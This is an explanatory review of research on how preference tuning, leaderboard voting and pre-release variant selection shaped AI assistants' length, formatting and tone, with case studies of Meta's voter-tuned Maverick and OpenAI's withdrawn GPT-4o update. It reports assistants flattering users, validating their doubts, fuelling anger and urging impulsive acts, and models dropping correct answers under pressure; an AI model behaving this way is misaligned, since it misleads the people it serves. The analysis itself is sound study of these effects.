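Preference tuning is therefore a plausible cause of these words, but the evidence is incomplete. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) extends the argument to a sentence pattern in which a writer states something and immediately corrects it with a stronger version. The paper describes this link as an inference, since it doesn't compare models before and after tuning.

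### Some habits were there before tuning

Such comparisons often show that part of a habit was already present in the base model. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) examined attention heads, the parts of a model that pass information between words, in a base version of Llama 3.1 and its tuned counterpart. In the later layers, the ten heads with the largest effect on sycophantic agreement had nearly the same effect in both versions. In the earlier layers, the tuned model's ten strongest heads had more than twice the effect they had in the base model (0.116 compared with 0.051). Training had thus strengthened an existing mechanism, but it included more than preference tuning, so the result doesn't show how much of the change came from people's choices.

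*Is Convergence Inevitable?* (Fortier, Chen and West, 2026) followed four open models with public intermediate versions through three stages: training on example answers, preference tuning, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable solutions. The researchers sampled 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended prompts and measured how similar the answers were in meaning. The answers were already very similar after the first stage, and the later stages made them only slightly more so. Preference tuning can't have caused the similarity that appeared before it. But the study's measure doesn't cover length or formatting, and an assistant could keep making the same points while presenting them more elaborately.

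Models may overuse some phrases even without preference tuning. *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* (2026) found that all 13 models it tested, including the small base model Pythia-410m, began too many sentences with "However". Instruction-tuned and leading commercial models diverged from human writing at least as much as the others.

Preference tuning can also reduce formatting. *The Last Fingerprint* (2026) found that the base version of Llama 3.1 8B produced 28 formatting features across ten essays, while the tuned version produced five. Em dashes fell from 0.49 per thousand words to none, whereas an OpenAI model used 14.03 per thousand. The paper concludes that developers' tuning can push the same tendency in opposite directions. But this was a small test of one Llama model, and nobody outside OpenAI can compare its assistants with their base versions.

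### How a style spreads without new votes

A developer can train a model on a rival's answers, which is a form of distillation. The new model learns the rival's style, and the developer needs no preference data of its own. If leaderboard votes helped shape the rival, they also influence the new model, even if its developer never looked at a leaderboard.

An experiment by Fortier and colleagues suggests how easily layout can spread this way. They added 30 metaphors written with Claude, all in the form "X is a Y", to 950 ordinary training examples for a Llama base model. The model learned to write metaphors in that form, even though none of the 30 was about the five topics they later tested, such as time and hope. Unusual ideas were harder to teach. After one example comparing time to a sandwich, the model still compared time most often to a river, and changing that took five to seven copies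 of the example. A developer that copies a rival's answers may therefore pick up their format more readily than their less familiar ideas.

Developers can also use an AI model instead of people to choose between answers. UltraFeedback, a public dataset with 64,000 prompts, uses GPT-4's judgements. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-4 favoured length, bold text and lists, as people did, but usually more strongly. It also favoured emojis and links, which Arena voters didn't. When two answers were identical except that one had emojis, GPT-4 Turbo chose that one about 87% of the time. An assistant trained on such choices could use more emojis even if no voter wanted them.

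How strongly preference data favours a trait depends on the instructions given to the rater. UltraFeedback showed less bias towards formatting than other data labelled by GPT-4, probably because GPT-4 had to score helpfulness, honesty and other qualities separately instead of giving an overall preference. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that AI judges tend to choose agreeable answers much more often than people do, so replacing human raters with AI could make assistants more sycophantic.

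Combining answers from several rival models may not restore much variety. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) found that models from different developers often give very similar answers to open-ended prompts, and warned that distillation could carry this similarity into later generations. The similarity doesn't prove copying, though. Fortier and colleagues think much of it comes from the text that all these models first learned from. Since major companies disclose little about their tuning data, outsiders usually can't tell whether a shared trait was copied or acquired separately.

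### Where the chain can break

Leaderboard votes shape an assistant directly only if its developer trains on them or on similar votes. None of the tuning experiments above trained an assistant on Arena's votes. A developer who does use such votes can still collect more data to counter a bias, set a larger β, or adjust the reward in other ways. A reward model may also predict the votes wrongly, for example by rewarding padding that people dislike. The resulting style would then come from an error in training, and a better reward model trained on the same votes might remove it.

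Mathematics and programming allow a more fundamental break from preference-based rewards, because a computer can often check whether an answer is right. If a correct solution earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, adding a compliment or a bold heading doesn't in itself raise the reward. Shapira and colleagues note that a properly designed checker shouldn't favour agreement with a user's error, since it can detect that the answer is wrong.

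Checkable rewards can still change style. By the covariance formula, answers will grow longer even if nobody votes for length, provided the longer ones are more often correct, for instance because they work through more steps. Fortier and colleagues also noticed more bold text in sample answers after training with checkable rewards than before, although bold text doesn't obviously help an answer pass a check. They didn't test why. Emails and personal advice usually have no correct solution to check, so developers still have to rely on people's preferences or on an AI model's imitation of them.

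## How developers choose among versions before release

Votes can shape an assistant even if its developer never trains on them. By the end of development, a company typically has several versions of a model that do about equally well overall but have different strengths. It can let voters compare them and then release the winner. If the winner happens to write longer answers than the others, users get a wordier assistant, although nobody set out to make it wordier.

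For this to affect style, the variants have to differ in style, and the developer has to give weight to the votes.

### Private tests on Arena

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) measured how common such testing was. Between January and March 2025, they ran about 5,800 battles on Arena and asked the unnamed models who they were. Most unreleased models named their developer. Meta had 27 unreleased models on the main leaderboard in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, and another 16 on the leaderboard for questions about images. Google had 10, Amazon 7 and OpenAI 3. None identified itself as Anthropic's, though 14 models never named a developer. The counts are approximate because models sometimes answer this question incorrectly.

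Arena lists scores only for models that the public can use, so a developer that tests 27 variants and releases one can keep the other 26 scores private.

Many of the researchers work at Cohere, an AI company that competes on Arena. They began the study after noticing that one of their models appeared in few battles, and they concluded that Arena had favoured a handful of large developers. Arena replied that it had published its testing policy in March 2024, that any developer may test as many variants as the site has room for, and that large companies submit more models because they build more. It also said that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI.

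This dispute matters more for the ranking's fairness than for its effect on style, because both sides agree that developers tested several variants before release.

The replies that Singh and colleagues recorded also show how much one developer's variants could differ in style. Most of Meta's models answered the question about their identity with something like "Llama, trained by Meta." A variant codenamed Spider opened one reply with "A refreshingly direct question!", gave its name and maker, added "That's it. No fluff", and continued for about another 100 words. Meta was therefore testing both terse and effusive variants with voters at around the same time. The researchers couldn't see the private scores, so they can't say which style did better.

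### Luck and real appeal

The two sides disagree most about how many points a developer gains by testing many variants and keeping the best. Part of that gain is luck and part is real, and these parts affect style very differently.

Suppose a developer tests ten equally good variants, and chance voting gives each score a typical error of 10 points. The highest of ten random draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner will seem about 15 points better than it is. New votes won't favor the winner in this way. If the test votes stay in the calculation, the overestimate falls to half once the model has twice as many votes, and to a fifth once it has five times as many.

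Now suppose that the variants also differ in how much voters really like them, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Independent sources of variation add as squares, so the winner's expected lead over the average variant is

1.54 × √(20² + 10²) = 34.4 points

The real part is in proportion to its share of the variance:

34.4 × 20² / (20² + 10²) = 27.5 points

Voters' preference for this variant accounts for 27.5 points, which will last. With that lead, it would beat the average variant about 54% of the time. The other 6.9 points are luck and will fade.

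The same method works for larger tests. Singh and colleagues calculate that a score based on 3,000 votes has an error of about 6.3 points. The last two rows of this table are based on that figure.

| Variants tested | Error in each score | Spread in real appeal | Winner's expected lead | Luck | Real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 15.4 | 15.4 | 0 |
| 10 | 10 | 20 | 34.4 | 6.9 | 27.5 |
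| 50 | 6.3 | 0 | 14.3 | 14.3 | 0 |
| 50 | 6.3 | 20 | 47.2 | 4.3 | 42.9 |

The two sides disagree less about the effect of luck than they appear to. Arena simulated identical models, starting from real Arena data, and estimated a boost of around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. For the same case, Singh and colleagues get 17.7 points. Their formula multiplies the error by √(2 ln N), where N is the number of variants, a standard approximation that overestimates the boost when N is this small. The exact average for 50 variants is 14.3 points, about midway between the two estimates.

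The main disagreement is over variants that differ in quality. Singh and colleagues count the whole lead as bias, and estimate it at about 56 points for 50 variants with a spread of 20. Their paper's summary of its main simulation is inconsistent, giving a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note from Arena, objects that these results depend entirely on the spread the researchers chose. It also argues that real differences in quality aren't bias, because helping to select the best model is "part of a benchmark's job".

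Both objections are fair, but neither shows that the real gain is small. The best evidence on its size comes from a test by Singh and colleagues, who submitted two identical copies of a small Cohere model to Arena. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069. Based on the margins of error, chance would produce a gap at least this large about a quarter of the time. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, a gap that chance would produce only about 3% of the time. This suggests that variants of one model can differ noticeably in appeal, but a single pair isn't enough to establish how much they typically differ.

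LMArena's defence is a reasonable answer to the charge of unfairness, but it also supports much of the case that leaderboards select for style. Choosing variants that won by luck would change style only at random. A lasting gain comes from something voters like, which may include length, formatting or tone. LMArena itself called it "a positive thing" when testing before release helps developers fit their models to people's preferences.

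### How little separates first place from second

Luck matters most at launch, when a new model has few votes and its developer most wants publicity. Willison (2025) reproduced the top of the ranking on April 17, 2025, when Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash had just entered in joint second place with 3,325 votes. Only 15 points separated the second-highest score from the fifth, about as much as a developer would gain by luck from testing 50 identical variants.

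In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, presented at the 2026 ICLR machine learning conference, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested how few votes they had to remove to change the top-ranked model. They used an older set of 57,477 Arena votes in which two versions of GPT-4 were nearly tied at the top. They estimated how much each vote affected the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes, and fitted all the scores again to check the result. Removing two votes, or 0.003% of the total, changed the leader.

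In those two votes, the second-placed GPT-4 lost to far weaker models, ranked 43rd and 45th. The Bradley-Terry model gives surprising results more influence, so these losses lowered GPT-4's score more than two losses to a close rival would have. Huang and colleagues had GPT-5.1 review the votes, and it judged both choices to be atypical of users' preferences.

The researchers were looking for the worst case. When they removed 1% of the votes at random, the same model stayed first in 77 of 100 trials, and when they removed 0.1%, it stayed first in 97% of trials. Arena treats models as tied when their margins of error overlap, and under that method, changing the top group required removing 29 votes. A similar ranking of basketball teams was also fragile. Removing 17 of about 110,000 games changed the top team. MT-bench, which uses 80 carefully designed questions and expert judges, was much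 more robust, and changing its leader required removing 92 of 3,355 votes.

Rank is therefore a poor guide to which of two leading models people prefer. A developer that imitates the top-ranked model may be copying the style of a model that came first because of two odd votes, which would be drift. But if two votes can decide first place, a habit that wins slightly more than half of several thousand battles can decide it too.

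A developer can choose among its own variants more reliably because it can look at scores instead of ranks. If each variant received 3,000 votes and their real appeal had a spread of 20 points, about 91% of the variation in scores would reflect real differences in appeal, so the developer could tell quite reliably which variants voters found more appealing.

### How much of the real gain is style?

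No one outside these companies can answer this directly, because that would require both the private scores and the variants' responses.

In the example of ten variants, real appeal has a standard deviation of 20 points. This would be the case if differences in substance had a standard deviation of 16 points, differences in style had one of 12, and the two were unrelated, since 16² + 12² = 20². Each contributes to the winner's lead in proportion to its variance, so style would account for 144/400 of the 27.5 points, or about 10.

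If the style differences were all in length, 10 points would correspond to about 0.23 units, using LMSYS's estimate of 43 points per unit. With the spread of 0.3 used earlier to illustrate a unit, the winner's answers would be about 15% longer than the average variant's. A developer that built each new set of variants around the previous winner would double the length of its answers in five rounds, even though nobody had trained the assistant to write more. Each winner would also be better in substance than the average variant it beat.

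The numbers are invented, and the doubling assumes that extra length keeps winning votes at the same rate. It probably doesn't, since added length did much less in the French data for answers that were already long. A developer could also give all its variants the same style instructions, leaving voters to choose mostly on substance. The effect of this kind of selection depends on how much the variants differ in style, as well as on what voters like.

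### Using battles as training data

Testing a variant also gives its developer real prompts, because a developer that runs its own model for Arena sees every prompt people send to it. More variants bring more prompts. Singh and colleagues report that Cohere's share of prompts rose from 5.9% to 19.4% when it went from one variant to three. They estimate that OpenAI's models had received 20.4% of all the data and Google's 19.2%, while 41 fully open-source models had received 8.9% between them.

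Arena objected that the last figure leaves out models such as Llama, whose parameters anyone can download but whose licences restrict their use, and put the share for all open models at 40.9%. The paper reports the restricted models separately, at 29.7%, which brings its total for open models to 38.6%, close to Arena's figure.

To test how training on Arena data affects a model, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a Cohere base model with seven billion parameters, varying only the share of training material that came from Arena battles. They had GPT-4o compare each model's answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts taken from Arena. They also gave the models MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

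| Share of training data from Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The Arena data more than doubled the win rate without making the model more knowledgeable. The model may have learned what Arena's users tend to ask, since 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word the next month. It may also have learned what winning answers look like. The win rates can't separate these explanations.

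Arena pointed out that ArenaHard uses an AI judge and no human votes, so the result doesn't show that a model would gain as much on the real leaderboard. This objection is important for style because GPT-4 usually favours length, bold text and lists more strongly than people do. A model that had picked up those habits could score higher with the AI judge than with voters. The experiment also trained the model to imitate examples rather than using preference tuning. It shows that training on Arena's data can produce a narrow gain, but not how much of that gain comes from style.

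### Meta's experimental Maverick

The clearest case of a developer building a variant for voters came in early April 2025, when Meta released Llama 4. The launch text, reproduced by Willison, advertised that one of the models, Maverick, had "an experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena". That score ranked second. *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), an independent survey of the models, treats the score as a marketing claim and separates it from the benchmark results.

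The experimental version differed from the one people could download. Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* reports that testers noticed the difference, and that Meta had labelled the experimental version as optimized for conversation. The site's operators published more than 2,000 of that version's battles and said that Meta should have made the customization clearer. The Decoder (2025), a technology news site, found that the published answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emojis.

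The operators then added the released version to the leaderboard, where it ranked 32nd by April 12. Style control had lowered the experimental version only from second to fifth.

Length and formatting therefore seem to explain only part of the difference between the two versions. Tuning for conversation may also have made the experimental version's answers more useful. Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, attributed early users' reports of uneven results to services that were still adjusting their software, and such problems could have reduced the released version's votes. The gap in ranks also exaggerates the gap in quality, because many models ranked between the two versions had nearly equal scores.

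Willison quotes Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, as saying on a podcast a few weeks later that it had been "relatively easy" to tune a version of Maverick that could be near the top, and that the released model had no such tuning. Zuckerberg added that many benchmarks were easy to game and that Meta would be guided mainly by what people wanted from its products. He had an obvious reason to play down a leaderboard on which Meta's released model had just done badly, but his claim that the tuning was easy is consistent with the two versions' ranks.

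The case is weaker evidence of selection than it first appears. It shows that a major developer could tailor a model to voters, and that the result was wordy, heavily formatted and full of emojis. But Meta didn't release that model for others to build on, and these accounts don't show that later models inherited anything from it.

### Did other developers aim at the leaderboard?

The Decoder thought other companies had probably optimized for Arena in similar ways, but gave no examples. The evidence is mostly circumstantial. One of the OpenAI models that Singh and colleagues found was called "gpt4o-lmsys-0315a-ev3-text", apparently after LMSYS, which originally ran Arena. The name suggests that OpenAI prepared a version for testing on Arena, but not that it changed the model's style.

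Google and OpenAI also traded first place unusually fast in November 2024. An experimental Gemini model took the lead on November 14, a new GPT-4o passed it on November 20, and another Gemini model regained the lead for Google the next day. Singh and colleagues argue that no company could develop a new model in a week, so Google had probably been testing several at once. That is plausible, but a company might have several models ready for reasons unrelated to voters' taste. Google described the second Gemini model as better at coding, reasoning and understanding images.

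At least one update went against the expected trend in style. In March 2025, OpenAI listed "fewer emojis" among the improvements in a new version of GPT-4o, which then reached second place on Arena, as Willison noted at the time. This fits the finding that emojis have almost no effect on Arena's voters, and it shows that a developer could reduce decoration and still rank high.

Several large developers clearly used Arena to compare unreleased models. Only in Meta's case did an executive describe tuning a model to rank highly.

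### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

The best-documented case of a developer choosing a flattering version is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI began rolling out on April 24, 2025, and withdrew within days. GPT-4o was then the model that most people used in ChatGPT. The case didn't involve a public leaderboard. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company trained, tested, and withdrew the update.

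OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, covering qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The April update added, among other changes, a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

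The formula for preference tuning shows how a modest new signal could have such an effect. Suppose the main signal lowers the reward for a flattering answer by 0.2, and β is 0.1. Tuning then multiplies the odds of flattery by exp(−2), or 0.14, so flattery becomes much less common. If users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings add 0.3, the net reward is +0.1, and tuning multiplies the odds by exp(1), or 2.7. The assistant then flatters more than it did before tuning, even though the main signal still penalizes flattery.

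Before launch, OpenAI put the update through its usual checks. Automated tests of its abilities and behaviour generally looked good. The company then ran an A/B test, giving a small number of users the new version. Such tests measure how often people press thumbs-up or thumbs-down, which answer they choose when shown two side by side, and how they use the product. The results suggested that people liked the update.

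Some of OpenAI's expert testers disagreed. They said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, and some were worried about its tone and style. But OpenAI hadn't specifically asked them to look for sycophancy, and none of its launch tests measured it. The company chose to trust the favourable numbers over a few people's impressions, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

The rollout finished on Friday, April 25. By Sunday OpenAI knew something was wrong. Besides flattering people, the model was validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. That night the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

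*Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on OpenAI's forum, quotes the company's first explanation, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Users give a thumbs-up, like a vote on Arena, as a first reaction, often before the drawbacks of an agreeable answer appear.

User approval could therefore favour the sycophantic version twice, first as a reward in training and again when OpenAI decided whether to launch. OpenAI can't say how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed, because the update combined several changes. But the A/B test clearly affected the launch decision, which makes this a well-documented case of users' preferences helping a more sycophantic variant get released. OpenAI then chose to discard the variant within days and promised to treat personality problems as reasons to block a launch.

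OpenAI's account doesn't mention Arena or any other public ranking. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, so the company could collect more reactions than any leaderboard. Without Arena, OpenAI would still have had the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the A/B test and the same reasons to launch.

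## How assistant style has changed across generations, and why

Answers on Arena became longer, more heavily formatted and more cheerful between 2024 and 2025. *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs* (Caoui, 2025) compared 106,134 battles from June to August 2024 with 135,634 from April to July 2025.

| Average answer | June–August 2024 | April–July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Length in tokens | 563 | 995 |
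| Bold passages | 6.2 | 18.0 |
| Bullet points | 5.0 | 14.5 |
| Numbered list items | 3.5 | 4.6 |
| Headers | 0.7 | 3.4 |
| Contains a table | 2% | 10% |
| Contains an emoji | 2% | 15% |
| Positive tone | 12% | 18% |
| Negative tone | 2% | 1% |
| Assertive ("You should do X") | 42% | 48% |
| Tentative ("This might help") | 16% | 14% |
| Years of schooling needed to read it | 12.4 | 13.0 |

Answers became longer and more densely formatted. Bold passages rose from about 11 to 18 per 1,000 tokens, and bullet points from 9 to 15. Conversations had slightly fewer turns in 2025, so longer conversations don't explain the longer answers.

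The change in tone was smaller. The share of answers labelled positive rose from 12% to 18%, and four in five answers were still neutral in 2025. An AI classifier labelled the tone, and its positive class included both praise for an "insightful question" and general encouragement, so the rise doesn't show how much of the new cheerfulness was flattery.

These averages give more weight to the models that Arena showed most often, whether or not many people used them elsewhere. One of the 2025 models was an experimental version of Maverick that Meta never released. Only four of the 103 models appear in both periods, so the change came almost entirely from new models replacing old ones.

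### Differences between developers

Caoui also estimated each model's style after allowing for the topic of the request and the time of year. Newer models generally wrote more. Models from xAI and Google wrote the longest answers, followed by OpenAI's, and Anthropic's wrote consistently shorter ones. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini put a table in roughly 30% to 40% of their answers, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 24%, but Anthropic's models rarely used one.

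Positive tone increased in newer models from OpenAI, Google and Meta but hardly changed in Anthropic's. Assertiveness rose in OpenAI's and Google's models but not in Anthropic's. The vocabulary of OpenAI's models became easier to read, while that of Anthropic's became harder. An industry-wide average hides these differences, and any explanation of the trend has to account for them.

### What voters liked

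Caoui used the votes to estimate how much people value each trait. He assumes that tastes vary from person to person and follow a normal curve, so the share of people who want more of a trait depends on the average taste divided by its spread. For emojis, the average is 0.093 and the spread is 1.176, which implies that 53% of people like them.

| Trait | Average taste | Spread between people | Implied share who like more of it |
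|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.694 | 1.098 | 74% |
| Tables | 0.207 | 0.852 | 60% |
| Numbered lists | 0.043 | 0.242 | 57% |
| Bold | 0.103 | 0.680 | 56% |
| Positive tone | 0.054 | 0.432 | 55% |
| Bullet points | 0.031 | 0.297 | 54% |
| Headers | 0.032 | 0.310 | 54% |
| Emojis | 0.093 | 1.176 | 53% |
| Assertive tone | −0.044 | 0.300 | 44% |
| Tentative tone | −0.215 | 0.256 | 20% |

Voters are fairly evenly divided on style features other than length and tentativeness. A developer that adds emojis to please the average voter will annoy almost as many people as it pleases. The averages for bullet points and headers are too close to zero to count as preferences.

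The shares are rough because, in the 2025 data, Caoui could follow people only within one session. Sessions averaged 1.2 battles, so the estimated spread of tastes depends heavily on the model's assumptions. The estimated effect of length also varies widely between his models. In the simplest, which assumes everyone has the same tastes, an extra 1,200 tokens or so improves an answer's odds of winning by 9%, much like the French estimate. In the fuller model, the same increase in length doubles the odds for a person with average tastes. Caoui warns that both figures probably include a preference for complete answers.

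### Did the new style benefit users?

Consumer surplus is the value people get from a product beyond what they pay for it. Caoui estimated how much this surplus grew between July 2024 and July 2025 for people with the mix of requests that ChatGPT receives. He first assumed that people pick the best model for each request. On his scale, the surplus rose from 4.60 to 6.35, or 38%. When he repeated the calculation with the 2025 models writing in the average style of 2024, it rose only to 5.66. By this estimate, 61% of the gain came from more capable models and 39% from changes in their style.

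Style accounted for 44% of the gain in practical advice, compared with 29% in coding. If people instead use one company's models for everything, the total gain is 54% and style's share is 42%. A survey estimated that the average American user got $98 a month of value from such models in 2024. Caoui uses that estimate to convert the total gains to money and gets about $37 a month, or $53 if people use only one company's models.

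The share he credits to capability also includes the benefit of having more models to choose from. His list has 11 models for 2024 and 22 for 2025, and in his first calculation, doubling the number of equally good models adds ln 2, or 0.69, even if none has improved. That is about two-thirds of the 1.06 he attributes to capability. On the other hand, he counts length as style, although some of the extra text must have been useful.

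These results are evidence that the new style was more than decoration, because people chose it over alternatives. But Caoui infers the benefit from the votes, so if voters overrate a long answer because it looks thorough, his method will count their mistake as a benefit.

### The record since mid-2025

Later evidence covers more recent models but measures different things. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) repeated the tests behind 50 widely cited findings, using 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. They fitted a trend to each effect and called a finding expired if no more than a fifth of the original effect remained by September 30, 2026. They found that 44% had expired, 34% had weakened, 16% had persisted and 6% had strengthened.

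Six of the 11 findings on sycophancy and deception had expired, including the tendency to abandon a correct answer when a user disputes it. But one of the three that strengthened was that models praise work more when the user says they like it. So assistants as a group have become better at defending facts and worse at giving impartial feedback. The trend doesn't hold for every model. The default GPT-5.4-mini that Naveed and Fain tested often gave way when a user kept insisting on a wrong answer.

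This split makes it misleading to speak of a single rise in sycophancy. The split could have arisen because developers can automatically check whether a factual answer is correct, but not whether a poem was praised too much. Queen and Zou measured how the effects changed, but not what developers did to change them.

In *Beyond "AI Language"*, Rudnicka and Juzek (2026) compared essays that six models had written for a 2024 study with essays that six models wrote from the same prompts in 2026. The topics were climate, global warming, maths anxiety and health misinformation. They also reran Mistral-7B, one of the original models, to check the procedure. They found a clear shift in style between the two groups, and large differences within each. In the 2026 group, some models used about 1,200 contractions such as "don't" per million words, and others used more than 30,000.

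An older comparison suggests that style has narrowed. In *More Aligned, Less Diverse*, Gude, Santos-Ríos and colleagues (2026) gave models the headline and first three words of *New York Times* stories and had them write the opening paragraphs. They measured grammatical variety with the Shannon index (−Σ p ln p, where p is each construction's share of the total). Two constructions used equally often score 0.69, and two used in a 9:1 ratio score 0.33. Newer models scored lower than those from 2023, while the newspaper's own writing hardly changed. The models' sentences grew from 18–20 tokens to 22–29, and the newer models favoured modifiers and coordinated phrases over specifics such as names and dates.

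However, the older models in that comparison were all base models, while the newer ones were instruction-trained. The two groups also got different prompts, because a base model can only continue a text. The result may therefore show what instruction training does to a model of any year, and it is weak evidence of how assistants changed between generations.

Evidence that assistants have turned towards plainer answers since OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 is mixed. OpenAI's GPT-5.3 rose sharply in the French ranking after adjustment for style because its answers were concise. But Caoui notes that OpenAI described GPT-5.1 as "warmer by default and more conversational". In Rudnicka and Juzek's test, GPT-5.4 Mini hit the 2,048-token limit in 4% to 16% of its essays, depending on the topic, while every other model did so in fewer than 0.5%. OpenAI has therefore released both terse and long-winded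 models since GPT-5, and a few models can't establish a trend for the industry.

### Did the voters change?

Assistants might also have changed because people began to expect more from them. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, tested this with 1,260,967 Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024. They used only models that stayed fixed, such as dated versions and models whose parameters anyone can download, so any change in the votes between the same two models had to come from the voters, their prompts or the site.

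For the same pair of models, the share of votes for "both bad" rose by 1.71 percentage points a month and averaged 17.1% over the whole period. Fourteen pairs were compared often in both 2023 and 2024, and the share rose in all of them, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. But when people picked a winner in 2024, the stronger model won as often as before.

Chen and colleagues explain this with a threshold. Voters call both answers bad when even the better one falls below the quality they expect. If two answers deserve scores of 60 and 50, a voter who expects 55 will choose the first and a voter who expects 65 will reject both, though both voters would agree that the first is better.

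Individual voters became harsher over time, by 1.90 points a month among those the researchers could follow for at least a month. Voters who joined in 2024 were also harsher from their first vote than those who joined in 2023. The researchers identified voters by network address, so some "voters" may have been several people sharing a connection. The rise in harshness remained after they controlled for the language, content and difficulty of prompts, and it occurred both while the site's design stayed the same and across design changes.

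Across the whole site, models improved about as fast as these standards rose. A typical model from August 2024 would have beaten one from May 2023 about 78% of the time, yet voters rated both answers bad about 20% of the time in both months. In Caoui's data, that share fell from 18.8% in mid-2024 to 11.4% in mid-2025, which suggests that models then improved faster than standards rose.

Higher standards give developers a reason to keep improving their assistants, but not necessarily to make them wordier, since voters who are harder to satisfy might want more detail or less padding. The battle log also had no answer text, so a steady preference for stronger models could hide a change in taste for formatting. Still, the result shows that developers can't compare approval ratings from different years as if users had applied the same standard.

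### What each explanation predicts

The rise in length and formatting has several possible causes, and they predict different patterns.

| Possible cause | Expected pattern |
|---|---|
| Different prompts or models on Arena | The trend shrinks when researchers compare like with like |
| Leaderboard votes | Traits that win votes spread, mostly at developers that test on Arena, and spread more slowly after style control |
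| Better answers | Length grows along with accuracy, while compliments and emojis stay rare |
| Feedback from a company's own users | Style changes most in popular chat products, with or without a leaderboard |
| Product design | Companies announce changes, and different companies go in different directions |
| Imitation | Developers' styles converge, and followers change after leaders |
| Chance | Traits rise at some developers and fall at others, whatever voters like |

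The change in assistant style could have more than one cause, and some causes can reinforce each other. For instance, a company's designers may want a warmer assistant because they have seen what wins votes.

### Different prompts and models

The mix of requests on Arena changed between Caoui's two periods. Among English battles, the share asking for practical guidance rose from 10.1% to 19.0%, and the share seeking information rose from 33.1% to 40.5%. Writing fell from 23.3% to 14.1%, and mathematics from 11.3% to 4.1%. Across all categories, the growing ones gained about 17.7 percentage points from the shrinking ones.

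This shift is too small to explain the extra length. For it alone to add 432 tokens to the average, answers in the growing categories would have to be about 2,400 tokens longer than answers in the shrinking ones (432/0.177), but the average answer in 2024 had only 563 tokens. By the same calculation, explaining the rise in bold text would require a gap of about 66 bold passages per answer, so the shift can't have played a large role there either.

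A change in the mix of requests could more easily explain the rise in positive tone. Positive tone would have to be 34 percentage points more common in the growing categories than in the shrinking ones, and the difference between giving advice and solving an equation may well be that large. But Caoui still found more positive tone in newer models from three developers after controlling for topic, so the mix of requests can't be the whole explanation.

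People may also have asked harder questions within each category, which these figures don't measure. Rudnicka and Juzek avoided that problem by using identical prompts, and style still changed. The mix of developers changed as well. Caoui's 2024 data include no models from xAI, whose later models wrote some of the longest answers. xAI's arrival therefore raised the average without any change in existing lines of models.

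### Leaderboard votes

If votes drove the change, the traits that voters liked should have become more common, and most did. For nine of the traits in Caoui's analysis, voters' average preference was clearly different from zero, and eight of those traits moved in the direction voters preferred. Length, tables, bold, emojis, numbered lists and positive tone all increased, while negative and tentative answers became rarer. The exception was assertiveness, which increased although voters slightly disliked it.

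If each of the nine traits were an independent coin toss, at least eight would match only 2% of the time. But longer answers tend to contain more of everything, so the traits aren't independent, and the match is weaker evidence than that figure suggests. The sizes of the changes also fit voters' preferences poorly. Headers became almost five times as common and bullet points almost three times, although voters had no clear average preference for either. Numbered lists, which voters slightly preferred, barely increased.

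A developer that kept its answers at the 2024 length would have been at a disadvantage in the uncorrected ranking. On LMSYS's measure, the gap between the 2024 length of 563 tokens and the 2025 length of 995 is 0.28, or about 0.9 units if the typical spread is 0.3. At 43 points per unit, that is worth about 40 points, so the longer answer would beat an equally good shorter one about 56% of the time.

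The differences between developers fit the leaderboard explanation quite well. In early 2025, Singh and colleagues found unreleased models from Meta, Google and OpenAI on Arena, but none that identified itself as Anthropic's. Positive tone increased at the first three companies but hardly changed at Anthropic, which also wrote the shortest answers. But if tone had stayed the same at one of the four for unrelated reasons, there was a one in four chance that it would be Anthropic. Meta, Google and OpenAI also run assistants with very large audiences, so feedback unrelated to Arena could also explain the contrast.

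LMSYS introduced style control, which adjusts the ranking for length and formatting, in August 2024, at the end of Caoui's first period. If developers had then aimed for the adjusted ranking, extra length and formatting would have helped them much less. Both kept increasing, which seems to be evidence against the leaderboard as the main cause of the increase.

It is a weak test, though, because the uncorrected ranking remained prominent. In April 2025, Meta could still advertise its experimental Maverick's second place in that ranking. Many models that people saw in mid-2025 had also inherited data and training methods from before the change. A fairer test would compare models whose development began after developers had switched to advertising the adjusted ranking.

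### Better and more complete answers

Some of the extra length surely reflects better answers. The fall in "both bad" votes suggests people found the 2025 models more useful, despite the earlier rise in standards. Voters also preferred models with higher benchmark scores. In Caoui's fuller statistical model, scoring ten points higher on a 100-point index of benchmark results raises an AI model's odds of winning by about 40%.

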